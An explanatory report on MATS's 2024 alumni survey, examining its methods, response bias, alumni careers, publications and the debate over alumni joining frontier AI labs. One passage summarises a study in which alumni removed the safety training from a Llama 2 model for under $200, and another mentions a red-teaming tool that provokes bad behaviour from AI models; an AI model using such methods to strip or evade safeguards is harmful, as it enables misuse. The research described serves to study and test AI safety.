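# The 2024 MATS Alumni Impact Analysis: what it found and what it can show

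## The MATS program and how the alumni survey was done

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) trains people to do research in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing great harm. Each participant (called a "scholar" in the period covered here and a "fellow" now) spends a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor, usually in Berkeley, California. In September 2024, MATS published the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of people from its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. MATS (2024) reported what 72 alumni were doing, what they had published, and how much of this they credited to the program.

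MATS aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, and its alumni's careers and papers are proxies for that reduction. Ryan Kidd, a co-founder of MATS, has pointed out that nobody can observe the reduction directly in the near term, and that observable measures might be badly misleading. For now, a judgement of the program has to rest on what its alumni went on to do and whether they would have done it without MATS.

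### The first four programs

MATS began as a small pilot at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). In late 2021 SERI asked the mentors of an introductory AI safety course to suggest promising participants, interviewed them, and put them through a paid six-week trial of ten hours a week. The trial covered alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, did all the mentoring. Each participant worked through Hubinger's reading list, then rewrote and expanded an existing piece of research. Hubinger used the results to decide who went on to two months of original work. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $195,000 in grants to support the pilot. Kidd, one of the participants, recalled on the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot ended up with five people.

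The next round, in summer 2022, was much bigger and set the pattern that nearly all the surveyed alumni would have known. Applicants applied to a particular mentor and answered questions that the mentor had written. SERI (2022) explained that it had asked each mentor for questions that would identify people they would be happy to supervise. Those accepted started with part-time reading and discussion online, did a two-week trial project to test whether they and their mentor suited each other, and then spent eight weeks in Berkeley. They received $6,000 for the online part and $16,000 at the end, plus accommodation and office space. One reader objected that making the Berkeley stage conditional on the trial would put off cautious students, who could lose a whole summer if it went badly.

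The terms for the following winter were similar. SERI (2022) promised scholars one to two hours a week with their mentor and seminars or workshops two or three times a week. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that also supported many scholars afterwards, funded the stipends. SERI said the main goal was to help scholars become, over time, "strong, independent researchers" who could contribute to AI alignment.

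The last of the four programs is the best documented. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), a group of MATS staff (some writing under forum usernames), reported that 461 people applied for the summer of 2023 and that mentors accepted 69, or about 15%. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 0% to 31%; the mentor who accepted no one found no applicant who met the standard. After a month of online training, 60 scholars went on to the research phase, ten of them remotely. About a quarter of scholars had complete control over their research direction, another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest fell in between. Halfway through, every scholar had to write a research plan that named the AI risk they were addressing and explained how the project would reduce it. At the end, each scholar gave a ten-minute talk.

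Besides mentoring, SERI MATS (2023) offered housing, travel and a shared office. Over the summer, the staff ran 23 seminars and nine workshops. They also employed five research and productivity coaches, whom they kept separate from the people evaluating scholars so that scholars could admit to problems without harming their prospects. Scholars who wanted to continue could apply for an extension of about three and a half months in London or Berkeley. The program accepted 25 of the 33 applicants, based mainly on their mentor's endorsement, the grade on their research plan, and whether they had found outside funding.

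MATS has given two figures for the stipend that summer. The alumni report gives $4,800 a month, but *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives $40 an hour, or about $6,400 for a month of full-time work. It explains that $4,800 was the reduced rate for the following winter, which MATS chose after alumni said they would have come for less. The retrospective is probably right, since it explains why the rate changed.

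For the two middle rounds, MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 scholars and seven mentors, and MATS's *Winter 2023* page lists 58 scholars and 17 mentors. Together with the pilot and the summer of 2023, that gives the population behind the survey:

| Program | Scholars | Mentors | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021-22 (pilot) | 5 | 1 | six-week part-time trial, then two months of research |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | five weeks online, eight weeks in Berkeley |
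| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | six weeks online, two months in Berkeley |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | four weeks online, eight weeks of research, mostly in Berkeley |

MATS was deliberately selective. Its staff believed that a small number of exceptional people would account for most of the program's impact, and they considered mentors' time their scarcest resource. "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant," they wrote. This approach is sensible for a program with few places, but it makes the program's effect harder to measure, because people selected this way may well have had good careers without MATS.

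By 2026 MATS was an independent nonprofit and had taken in 631 researchers since late 2021, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* page. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, twice as many participants as in the summer of 2023. MATS (2026) announced a move to three programs a year.

### Who answered

MATS ran the survey in early to mid 2024. The year before, its staff had said it was too early to judge the career benefits of the summer 2023 program and had promised a post on alumni outcomes six to twelve months on. When the survey ran, alumni of the pilot were about two years out of the program. Summer 2023 alumni had finished in September, or at the start of January if they took the extension, so some had barely had time to look for a job.

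Seventy-two alumni answered, which MATS reports as a response rate of 46%, so about 157 people received the survey. The four cohorts in the table add up to 154. In spring 2024, MATS counted 213 scholars since it began, and subtracting the 63 in the winter 2023-24 program, which the survey left out, gives 150. MATS therefore seems to have asked more or less everyone from the first four programs, and the gaps in the data come from people who did not reply.

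Several more alumni completed the survey in September 2024 or later. MATS (2024) excluded these late responses from its statistics, as it explained in a comment on the copy of the report posted to the forum LessWrong. The exclusion affects the small count of alumni working on AI capabilities.

A response rate of 46% is not bad for a survey of busy people, but about 85 alumni did not reply. This could cause non-response bias, the error that arises when people who reply differ from those who do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the 157 alumni still worked in AI safety and 57 had left the field. If 60 of the first group and 12 of the second replied, 83% of the 72 respondents would work in AI safety, compared with 64% of all alumni. The survey would overstate the share by almost 20 percentage points even if everyone answered truthfully.

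Something like this probably happened to some degree in 2024, since people who have drifted away from AI safety have less reason to open a long form from an old training program. MATS described a later alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni." There could also be some skew in the other direction, if alumni with the most demanding jobs were too busy to answer.

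Education is the only background fact that allows a rough check on whether the respondents were representative. Of those who replied, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. In the summer 2023 cohort, 13% of scholars held a PhD when they took part, so people with doctorates may have been somewhat more likely to reply. This is weak evidence because it covers only one of four cohorts, and some scholars will have finished a doctorate since taking part. Even if the degrees matched perfectly, people with successful careers might have been more likely to reply than people without.

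### What MATS asked

Some questions had fixed categories. For their current work, alumni could choose one or more options, such as "working/interning on AI alignment/control", "conducting alignment research independently" or "working/interning on AI capabilities". (Control is research on keeping an AI system safe even if it turns out not to share its makers' goals; capabilities work mainly makes systems more powerful.) Some alumni on safety teams at AI companies chose both alignment and capabilities. The categories show broadly what kind of work a person had in mind, but they don't measure its quality.

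MATS also asked alumni to rate parts of the program, with "most valuable part of MATS" as the highest rating. Fellow scholars received one of the top two ratings from 82% of alumni, compared with 72% for mentorship, even though the program is built around its mentors.

MATS also asked open questions. It invited alumni to spend no more than five minutes describing their career plans, and to add any "other impactful outcomes" of the program. It gave founding a new alignment organisation as an example, and said that most people would probably leave the box empty. It also asked whether MATS had made any outcome worse. Many wrote no, but others had complaints, and MATS printed several. One person had lost time to the required research plan and talk. Another called the whole experience "slightly negative" and came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community.

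The most important questions ask about MATS's influence on publications and other outcomes. Alumni could say that "possibly" or "probably" no version of an outcome would have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped it up by less or more than six months, or that MATS had made its quality somewhat or much higher. These options are meant to measure counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. One scholar in the summer of 2023 told Rocket and colleagues that without MATS the same internship would have gone ahead with the same mentor, but remotely and in a much worse environment. If that scholar went on to publish a paper, MATS could claim only what the time in Berkeley added. That might be a better paper, the same paper sooner (usually called acceleration), or the whole paper if the remote internship would not have produced one.

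Such cases were common. When the staff asked that cohort what they would otherwise have done with the summer, half said they might have done research on their own, 46% might have studied independently, and 41% might have worked at a technology company (people could give several answers). Many would therefore have been trying to do something similar with less help.

The influence questions are difficult to answer because alumni have to imagine what would have happened without MATS. MATS had no comparison group of similar people who had not taken part, so it relied on these guesses instead. The answers can also be inconsistent. One person who had organised two conferences reported that probably no version would have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped things up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. The person may have ticked different options for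 different conferences, but it still makes little sense to say that MATS sped up a conference that would not have happened without it.

### Who wrote the report and who paid for it

MATS produced the report itself. The primary author posts under the name utilistrutil. Laura Vaughan and Kali Richards helped with the data analysis, Juan Gil and a colleague who posts as yams helped with the editing, and Kidd scoped, managed and edited the project. Kidd was then co-executive director of MATS and had been in the pilot, so Kidd was also part of the population being surveyed. Gil and Vaughan had co-written the staff's earlier account of the summer 2023 program.

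MATS thanks Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors, Craig Falls, the Foresight Institute and several donors on Manifund, a website for charitable funding. It says that without them it would have been unable to run upcoming programs or keep staff who were essential to the report. So the same money supported both the program and its evaluation, and at least one of these funders, Open Philanthropy, had backed MATS since the pilot. The report ends with an invitation to donate to the summer 2025 program. When raising funds for that program, MATS (2024) put the cost of each additional scholar at $35,000.

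The people who chose the survey questions and decided which percentages went into the summary worked for an organisation that needed the next round of donations. This doesn't make the figures wrong. MATS published criticism from its alumni and corrected a mistake in public, and few outsiders could have persuaded 72 of its former scholars to fill in a long form. Kidd has conceded that an independent analysis by a capable team is "obviously to be preferred" to one by the program or its funders. In Kidd's view, the obstacle is that such a team would need serious expertise in both AI safety strategy and data analysis, and even the field's grantmakers were struggling to hire people who had it.

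## What alumni said about their jobs, publications and new organisations

### Current work

When MATS asked alumni what they were doing now, 49% (35 people) said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% (21 people) said they were doing alignment research independently. Together that is 78%, or 56 of the 72 respondents. Alumni could tick more than one kind of work, so anyone who ticked both of these would be counted twice in that total. Probably nobody did, because someone employed to do alignment research has little reason to call the same work independent.

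Alumni's descriptions of their work show how broad these categories were. One respondent had a research post at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI agents. Another was co-founding a company with an AI safety product. One was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and continuing research begun at MATS. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Someone else was working on a project at AI Safety Camp, another training program. A postdoctoral researcher worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

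MATS published these descriptions without saying which option each person had ticked. The person at AI Safety Camp could have chosen either of the two alignment options, and the postdoc could have chosen independent research or neither. The 78% includes students and perhaps some people working part-time or unpaid, so it is not an employment rate. It may also leave out work that many people would count as AI safety, such as one respondent's work on AI policy in the US government, which doesn't clearly fall under "alignment/control".

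These figures describe only the people who replied, and about 85 did not. The share of all 157 alumni doing alignment work could therefore range from 36% (56 people), if none of the non-respondents were doing it, to 90% (141 people), if all of them were. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. If half of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, the overall share would be 63%.

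The claim that most alumni were doing alignment work requires a much weaker assumption about non-respondents. It holds if at least 23 of the 85 (27%) were doing such work, which seems likely given that they had gone through a selective alignment program a year or two earlier. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that most alumni stayed in alignment, but much weaker evidence that 78% did.

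### Getting hired

Just over half of respondents (54%, or 39 people) had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. That figure leaves out everyone who applied but didn't get past the first round, so it isn't the success rate of all alumni who looked for work. MATS doesn't report how many people were left out this way, or how many never applied, perhaps because they were happy in a PhD.

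Multiplying the two figures gives 0.54 × 0.64 ≈ 0.35, so about 35% of respondents, or 25 people, accepted an offer if those who gave no details accepted offers at the same rate as those who gave them. If their rate was lower, the share is lower too. Their rate was probably no higher, since people with a new job have more reason to describe it.

Alumni reported 25 accepted offers, but 35 people said they were working or interning on alignment or control. Both numbers can be right, because founders and graduate students don't usually get their positions through job interviews, and some alumni may have stayed on with a mentor or returned to an old employer. An accepted offer could also be for a job that had not started, as with one respondent who was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at the AI company Anthropic in June.

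MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, a recruitment page from 2026, profiles several alumni of the surveyed programs. Thomas Larsen, who took part in summer 2022 and the following winter, went on to MIRI and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. Johannes Treutlein, also from summer 2022, started a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley, and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Nina Panickssery joined Anthropic as a research scientist after the summer 2023 program. MATS chose these people to attract applicants, so their careers are probably better than the average alumnus's.

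### Publications

Forty-nine respondents (68%) had published alignment research during or since MATS. The share among all alumni is between 31% and 85%, by the same calculation as before.

The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45%, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. It can't be all 72 respondents, because 32 people would be 44% and 33 would be 46%. It fits the 49 people who had published something, since 22 of them would be 45%. In that case, 31% of all respondents had written a LessWrong post. MATS may also have counted publications instead of people, so the number of people who wrote one could be different.

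A figure about MATS's influence has a similar problem. MATS says that "for 78% of respondents", their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of respondents had published anything, so the 78% must be a share of a smaller group. The most likely group is again the 49 who had published, since 38 of 49 is 78%. The same percentage appears in the results on current work by coincidence.

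LessWrong posts aren't peer reviewed and range from short notes to full research reports, so "published alignment research" is quite a low bar. Some alumni did much more than that. MATS's *Summer 2023* page lists papers by that cohort, and the most cited, with 1,062 citations by 2026, is *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Cunningham's team trained a second network to re-describe the model's internal activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features were easier to interpret than those found by other methods.

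Another paper on the list tested debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two language models with access to the relevant information argued for different answers, and a judge without that information picked one. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% in a simple baseline to 88%, and that of weaker AI models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Two members of the cohort, Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade, worked with colleagues to remove the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. They concluded that such training does little to prevent misuse once a company has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

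Papers from the earlier programs included more theoretical work. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied predictions that influence the outcome they predict, such as a public forecast about the stock market. Standard scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but the researchers showed that the rules generally fail to do this when the forecast can change the result. Panickssery's paper on steering a Llama 2 model by altering its internal activity won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

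A count of people who have published doesn't show how often their papers were cited or what part they played in them. The papers on the summer 2023 list have anywhere from six citations to more than a thousand. Cunningham was the first of five authors on one paper, while another scholar in the cohort was one of more than 50 authors on a paper presenting a test of dangerous knowledge in language models. Both scholars could answer yes to the survey question.

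Data on later cohorts provide a rough check on the 68%, because MATS now tracks papers itself instead of relying on alumni to report them. MATS's 2026 analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, covers 51 fellows whose last program was winter 2023-24 or its extension. Of these, 33 (65%) had at least one paper. This is close to the survey figure and doesn't depend on who answered a form, so the 68% is less likely to be hugely inflated. The comparison is loose because the later fellows had been out of the program for about two years or more, while some survey respondents had finished only months before. Among the newest fellows in the tracking data, who had finished about six months earlier, only 12 of 87 had a paper. LessWrong posts are quicker to produce than papers, which may be why so many respondents had already published something.

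One publication was often not enough to make scholars feel secure. At the end of the summer 2023 program, 75% of the cohort told MATS that their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment. Rocket and colleagues found that over 60% of scholars in the next cohort said the same.

### New organisations

Several alumni used the open question about other outcomes to say that they had founded an organisation. Four names appear in the answers that MATS published:

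- **Apollo Research** is an alignment organisation in London. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was a scholar in winter 2022-23.
- **Timaeus** studies how AI systems change during training, partly using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, was in the same cohort and stayed for the extension.
- **Cadenza Labs** appears in the answers simply as a new alignment organisation.
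- **PRISM Eval** built an automated system for provoking bad behaviour from AI models in order to find their weaknesses. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, a co-founder, presented it at the AI summit in Paris and has since left to start another company.

Founders gave MATS varying amounts of credit for these organisations, and some gave it a great deal.

Other answers were much more modest. One person had interested more people at their university in alignment, and their adviser was going to offer a course on AI safety. Another said mainly that they now knew more people in the field and heard about more opportunities. MATS published only a selection of the answers and did not say how many respondents were founders, so it isn't possible to work out what share of respondents founded organisations. Two co-founders of the same organisation could also have answered separately. In 2026 MATS said that around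 10% of all its alumni had co-founded AI safety startups, which would be about 45 of the 446 fellows it had trained by then.

The number of people who answered this question is uncertain too. MATS says that 20% of respondents reported an additional outcome and then refers to "these 16 respondents", but 16 out of 72 is 22%. No whole number of people out of 72 rounds to 20%, since 14 would be 19% and 15 would be 21%. Sixteen people would be 20% of about 80, so MATS may have included some of the late replies that it left out of its other statistics, but it gives no explanation.

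The education figures don't quite fit 72 people either. The 40-40-20 split between bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and PhDs would be exact for 70 people, so two respondents may have skipped the question. These gaps are too small to change the overall picture, but the numbers of people given here are reconstructed from rounded percentages, and those percentages may not all be based on the same number of respondents.

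### Connections and the help alumni still wanted

The professional connections alumni most often reported making were with research collaborators (63%) and mentors or advisers (54%). About 11 people (15%) had made none of the listed kinds of connection. Every scholar had a mentor during the program, so the 54% presumably refers to something narrower, such as a relationship that lasted or an adviser beyond the assigned mentor.

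One respondent said the program had led to a desk at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that MATS's leaders had co-founded, and that they had made friends at several research organisations through it. Another described independent research as gruelling and lonely, and doubted that they would be as committed to the field without the people they had met. The figures on current work show 21 respondents doing independent research, but some of them may have wanted a job in a team.

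More alumni gave high ratings to peers (82%) than to mentorship (72%), but peers didn't necessarily contribute more. Each figure combines the top rating with the one below it, "significant portion of value added", so the figures don't show which of the two people valued most. When MATS asked the summer 2023 cohort directly, 61% said that at least half the value of the program had come from their mentor. The value of mentorship also varied by mentor. According to MATS, the less valuable mentors tended to have very little time for their scholars or little experience of mentoring, while the most valuable included several safety researchers at leading AI companies.

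Even so, 46% of respondents said that more connections to research collaborators would help them at this stage of their careers. MATS found this notable because the median scholar from summer 2023 had met six potential collaborators during the program. The cohort's end-of-program survey gives a slightly lower figure, an average of five, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so some scholars met many potential collaborators and others probably met hardly any. Scholars may also not be working with the people they met a year later, when they may live in different countries or have moved on to different topics.

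Job recommendations were the other common request, from 39% of respondents. MATS had run career fairs for its scholars, including one in summer 2023 with 12 organisations and independent researchers. Many respondents were pursuing academic careers or considering government and policy work. Those staying in research often wanted to do mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how AI models work by studying their internal parts. Some had clear plans, including one who had about ten projects in mind and meant to start with the quick ones that other researchers could build on. A different respondent had spent years applying for every AI safety job that fitted their constraints and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. They were beginning to doubt they could make a useful difference in the field.

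## Alumni at frontier labs and later counts of where alumni work

The survey's published results don't show how many alumni had gone to frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The answer "working/interning on AI alignment/control" would have covered safety researchers both at Anthropic and at a small nonprofit. People in AI safety disagree about whether joining a lab makes AI safer or mainly helps the lab, so for some readers this was the most important missing number.

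A reader on LessWrong asked what percentage of scholars had gone on to work at labs in any role. Kidd replied that alumni in safety roles at labs had generally chosen the survey's alignment option. He said the survey data on employers was incomplete, but the information was usually public, so MATS was looking up each alumnus and would share the results separately. In another comment, he promised a further alumni evaluation with more scholars and longer-term data. The new career figures Kidd gave in January 2026 still did not separate labs from other employers.

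### The share working on capabilities

The closest figure in the 2024 report is the share of alumni working on AI capabilities. MATS has given four versions of it:

| Share | Where MATS gave it | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | a comment in spring 2024 | unclear; 2 of 54 and 3 of 81 both fit |
| 7% | the report as first posted | 5 of 72 |
| 1.4% | the report after a correction | 1 of 72 |
| 4.1% | the note explaining the correction | 3 of 74 |

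The 3.7% figure comes from a discussion of an earlier MATS report. Kidd added there that one alumnus had joined a capabilities team at a lab and moved to safety projects as soon as they could. The figure can't be a share of the final 72 respondents, because two people would be 2.8% and three would be 4.2%. Kidd was probably using an incomplete set of replies, or one that covered different cohorts.

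The first posted version of the report listed five alumni who had chosen the capabilities option. Two of them had not completed the program before winter 2023-24, so they didn't belong to the four cohorts in the survey. Two of the other three were late respondents whom MATS left out of its statistics, which left one person out of 72.

In its correction, MATS also reported the figure with the two late respondents added back in, 3 of 74, but called it misrepresentative because several other alumni had also replied late. The objection is fair, because adding only the late respondents who worked on capabilities would exaggerate the share of alumni doing that work. It would be better to add all the late replies. If there were about eight in total, the share would be 3 of 80, or 3.8%.

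The 1.4% figure is too low for the alumni as a whole. At least three of the roughly 157 people surveyed chose the capabilities option, which is 1.9% even if nobody else in the four cohorts was doing such work. The late replies also hint at non-response bias. Only one of the 72 people who answered on time chose capabilities, compared with two of the "several" who answered late. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with people who had moved into capabilities being slower to answer a survey from an AI safety program.

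However, not everyone who ticked the box was clearly doing capabilities work. MATS published the three people's job descriptions. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, and improving it makes models more powerful, so almost anyone would call this capabilities work. Another described their job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which is a mixture. The third worked at an incubator run by the company Entrepreneur First, on startups meant to boost AI safety. MATS doesn't say which of the three replied on time, so the 1.4% could be only the person at the incubator.

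### Counts that don't rely on the 2024 survey

Christopher Clay later assembled a dataset of 647 participants and alumni from nine AI safety training programs, including 218 people from MATS. The work began as a summer research project. Clay used people's profiles, so the dataset doesn't depend on who chose to answer a survey. When a reader asked how many of these fellows worked for frontier labs, Clay estimated that around 30, or 4.5%, did so outside the labs' safety teams.

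The career estimates relied on data extracted by AI tools and on Clay's own judgement, rather than a formal definition, of who worked in AI safety. Clay said to treat them as directional. The 4.5% is also an average over very different programs, some of which train people for policy or journalism. If the 30 or so people were spread evenly across the dataset, about ten would be from MATS. If all of them were from MATS, they would make up about 13% of its 218. The count may include people outside safety teams whose policy or security jobs have little to do with making models more powerful, and it leaves out people doing capabilities work at smaller companies.

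The dataset is clearer about how many people went on to another training program. Only 15 of the 218 people from MATS (6.9%) did, compared with 11.1% across all nine programs and 20.2% at ERA, another research fellowship. Some people in the dataset were still in their programs and had not yet had the chance, but MATS seems to be the last training program for most of those who take it.

Kidd gave MATS's own newer figures in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that 80% of the 446 fellows MATS had trained, which would be about 357 people, had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, and that about 98% were employed in some capacity. He used "permanent" loosely, including independent researchers living on grants.

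The 80% is very close to the 78% in the 2024 survey, even though it covers nearly three times as many alumni. Kidd did not explain in the interview how MATS had calculated the 80%. The match is more reassuring if MATS looked up every alumnus, as it had said it would, because non-response bias should then be small. If MATS relied on survey replies, the new figure could have the same bias as the old one. MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 alumni survey, most of them from people in recent programs.

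### Eight safety jobs for each capabilities job

A much less favourable figure for capabilities work came up in a discussion of Asya Bergal's 2026 post, *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Bergal, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argued that programs that bring people into the field, including MATS, have been extremely valuable and that too few people want to run them. One commenter worried that such programs also supply people to capabilities teams and so bring dangerous AI closer.

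Another commenter answered with the 2024 survey, which had about three people working on capabilities for every 100 working on alignment or control, excluding independent researchers. Someone writing on behalf of MATS, who referred to "our alumni", then cited MATS's career data, which follow alumni over time. Those data showed one capabilities role for every eight safety roles. That is 12.5 for every 100, more than four times the survey's ratio.

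Combining this ratio with Kidd's 80% suggests that roughly 10% of all alumni were working on capabilities, or about 45 people if 357 worked in safety. Roughly 8% would be in other kinds of work, given that 98% had a job. The two figures may use different definitions of a safety role. If the 8 to 1 ratio leaves out independent researchers, the share in capabilities would be lower, but it would have to be much lower to approach 1.4%.

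The survey and the longitudinal data could both be accurate for the people they cover. Alumni of the early programs have had two more years to change jobs, most of the 446 took part after the survey's four cohorts, and AI companies have been hiring quickly. Still, the 8 to 1 ratio is the better guide to where alumni work now, because it comes from MATS itself, goes against its interests, and doesn't depend on one person's answer. The 1.4% is not good evidence that hardly any alumni go into capabilities work.

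The person from MATS did not find the ratio worrying. They thought the program would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, though they said one for every ten "isn't crazy" either. By either estimate, 8 to 1 is at least 80 times the break-even ratio.

The argument for such a low threshold is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so each new person makes more difference there. The commenter who cited the survey illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

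This example shows less than it seems to because the 500 extra capabilities researchers would still make AI advance faster. Whether the 500 extra safety researchers make up for that depends on how much each group achieves. A better ratio doesn't help if safety research needs a certain number of years and the extra capabilities researchers shorten the time available. The argument works only if capabilities teams would have found equally good people anyway, or if an additional person on a large team makes very little difference. Both are plausible for companies that can pay as much as the frontier labs do, but nobody in the discussion gave evidence for a figure like 100 to 1. In 2023, Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* had listed encouraging people who end up advancing capabilities among several "real and important concerns".

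The ratio also assumes a clear line between safety and capabilities. A third commenter pointed out that methods for controlling today's models can speed up capabilities without solving the problem of controlling much more powerful systems. Kidd more or less agrees that the line is blurred and told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". Kidd's example was training models on human ratings of their answers. Researchers developed the technique partly for safety, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell and drew a lot of money into the field. Kidd thought someone else would soon have developed it anyway and was undecided on whether it had been good overall.

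### Whether lab safety jobs are a good outcome

The argument over lab jobs goes back to spring 2024, when MATS asked its winter 2023-24 scholars which organisations they wanted to see at a career fair. The top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, suspected that most scholars could do more good elsewhere, such as at the new government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, at METR (a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities), or at new organisations they founded themselves.

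Kidd replied that scholars wanted to continue their research, and that the labs had some of the best teams for it. In that cohort, 44% worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control, compared with 18% on tests and demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Founding an organisation was hard because funding was scarce, and a survey about a career fair would miss people who hoped to found one.

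Akash did not think this settled the matter. Scholars' research interests might be the reason they wanted to work at labs, or a result of it. MATS chose the mentors and helped select the scholars, so it was partly responsible for what its scholars wanted. The labs were also popular, well-funded employers, while governments struggled to hire technical people. Akash questioned whether MATS should be "an upskilling program for the scaling labs" and would have added many more mentors in AI governance.

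Kidd said that MATS had tried to recruit such mentors, mostly without success. For its next two programs, it had approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security, and seven more people had expressed interest. Four governance mentors were confirmed for summer 2024. Kidd later wrote that 87% of alumni were interested in working at a government AI safety institute and that several already worked at the British one. This suggests that scholars are not committed to working at the labs, although interest in a government job does not mean they would take one.

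Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a MATS mentor, defended the labs' safety teams but acknowledged that he was obviously biased. He thought it extremely important for whichever company builds human-level AI to have a world-class alignment team. He also said that labs were better places for early-career researchers to learn engineering, and that some research needed direct access to the most advanced models. He agreed with the critics that it was bad if scholars were joining capabilities teams.

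The argument about access to models seems weaker for interpretability, the largest field in that cohort, than for some other research. Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution interview that people outside the labs keep producing excellent interpretability work on freely available models, which are about as capable as the leading models were a generation earlier. Research on how weaker models or people can supervise stronger ones depends more on the latest systems. Nanda's other two arguments don't depend on access.

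Kidd's case for lab jobs was mainly about who would fill them. MATS expected its alumni to have more research experience than other applicants and to care more about reducing AI risk. A stronger applicant pool would probably lead labs to hire more safety staff overall. Senior lab researchers could also work with a scholar for up to six and a half months before deciding whether to hire them. Kidd even preferred capabilities researchers who cared about the risks, though this benefit had to be weighed against the program's boost to their research skills.

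As evidence that scholars did care, Kidd cited mentors' ratings of scholars' commitment to reducing AI risk. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of scholars scored at least 6. Another commenter objected that many of these mentors worked at labs and so were poorly placed to judge whether scholars wanted lab jobs for the right reasons.

Kidd then reported that mentors at labs gave an average rating of 7.3, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. Among scholars who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of the rest. Kidd thought that lab mentors probably both judged more strictly and had more of the less committed scholars. The commenter found the second explanation much more likely. These ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because no scholar's commitment was rated by both kinds of mentor, and only about nine people in the cohort scored 5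 or lower.

Money may matter too. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd estimated that a junior engineer at a frontier lab might earn about $350,000 a year, while research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, earned between $100,000 and $170,000, or perhaps more by then. METR was an exception, paying over $300,000 for most roles. MATS pays less than technology companies pay their interns, to discourage people who are mainly after money. But this does little to deter anyone who sees the program as a route to a lab, because the income lost over a few months is small compared with the salary that might follow.

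In the 2026 discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that some programs for growing the field were very good for the world and others very bad. He thought the best short test was whether a program mostly sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. Another commenter hoped that recent recruitment efforts would produce few new lab employees and called this "a plus not a minus". Someone who holds this view would want to know how many of the people on the safety side of MATS's 8 to 1 ratio work at labs.

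## How much of this did MATS cause?

Most respondents stayed in AI safety and most had published something. But MATS had picked them from a large pool of applicants, and many would have tried to do safety research without it. MATS has mostly tried to estimate its contribution by asking alumni.

### What alumni credited to the program

The best-known figure MATS published is the 78% who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That percentage is most likely of the 49 respondents who had published, so it would be about 38 people, or 53% of all 72 respondents.

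MATS published only the combined total for "possibly" and "probably", though it should know the split, and the split matters a lot. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication depended on MATS, and "probably" means 80%. Then about eight of the 38 people owed their publication to MATS if they all chose "possibly", and about 30 did if they all chose "probably".

Even an answer of "probably" applies only to one particular piece of work. A scholar who wrote a paper on a mentor's topic can truthfully say it would not exist without MATS, but might have written a different paper otherwise. In that case, MATS added only the difference in value between the two. Half of the summer 2023 cohort had said they might otherwise have spent the summer doing research on their own.

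Fewer alumni reported gains in speed or quality. Ten percent said MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Another 8% said the quality was much higher. If these are also shares of the 49, they represent five, seven and four people. The numbers may be low partly because alumni who think their paper would never have happened without MATS have no reason to say it came sooner. MATS gave no figure for how much sooner alumni got their first job in the field, which matters more for a program that trains people.

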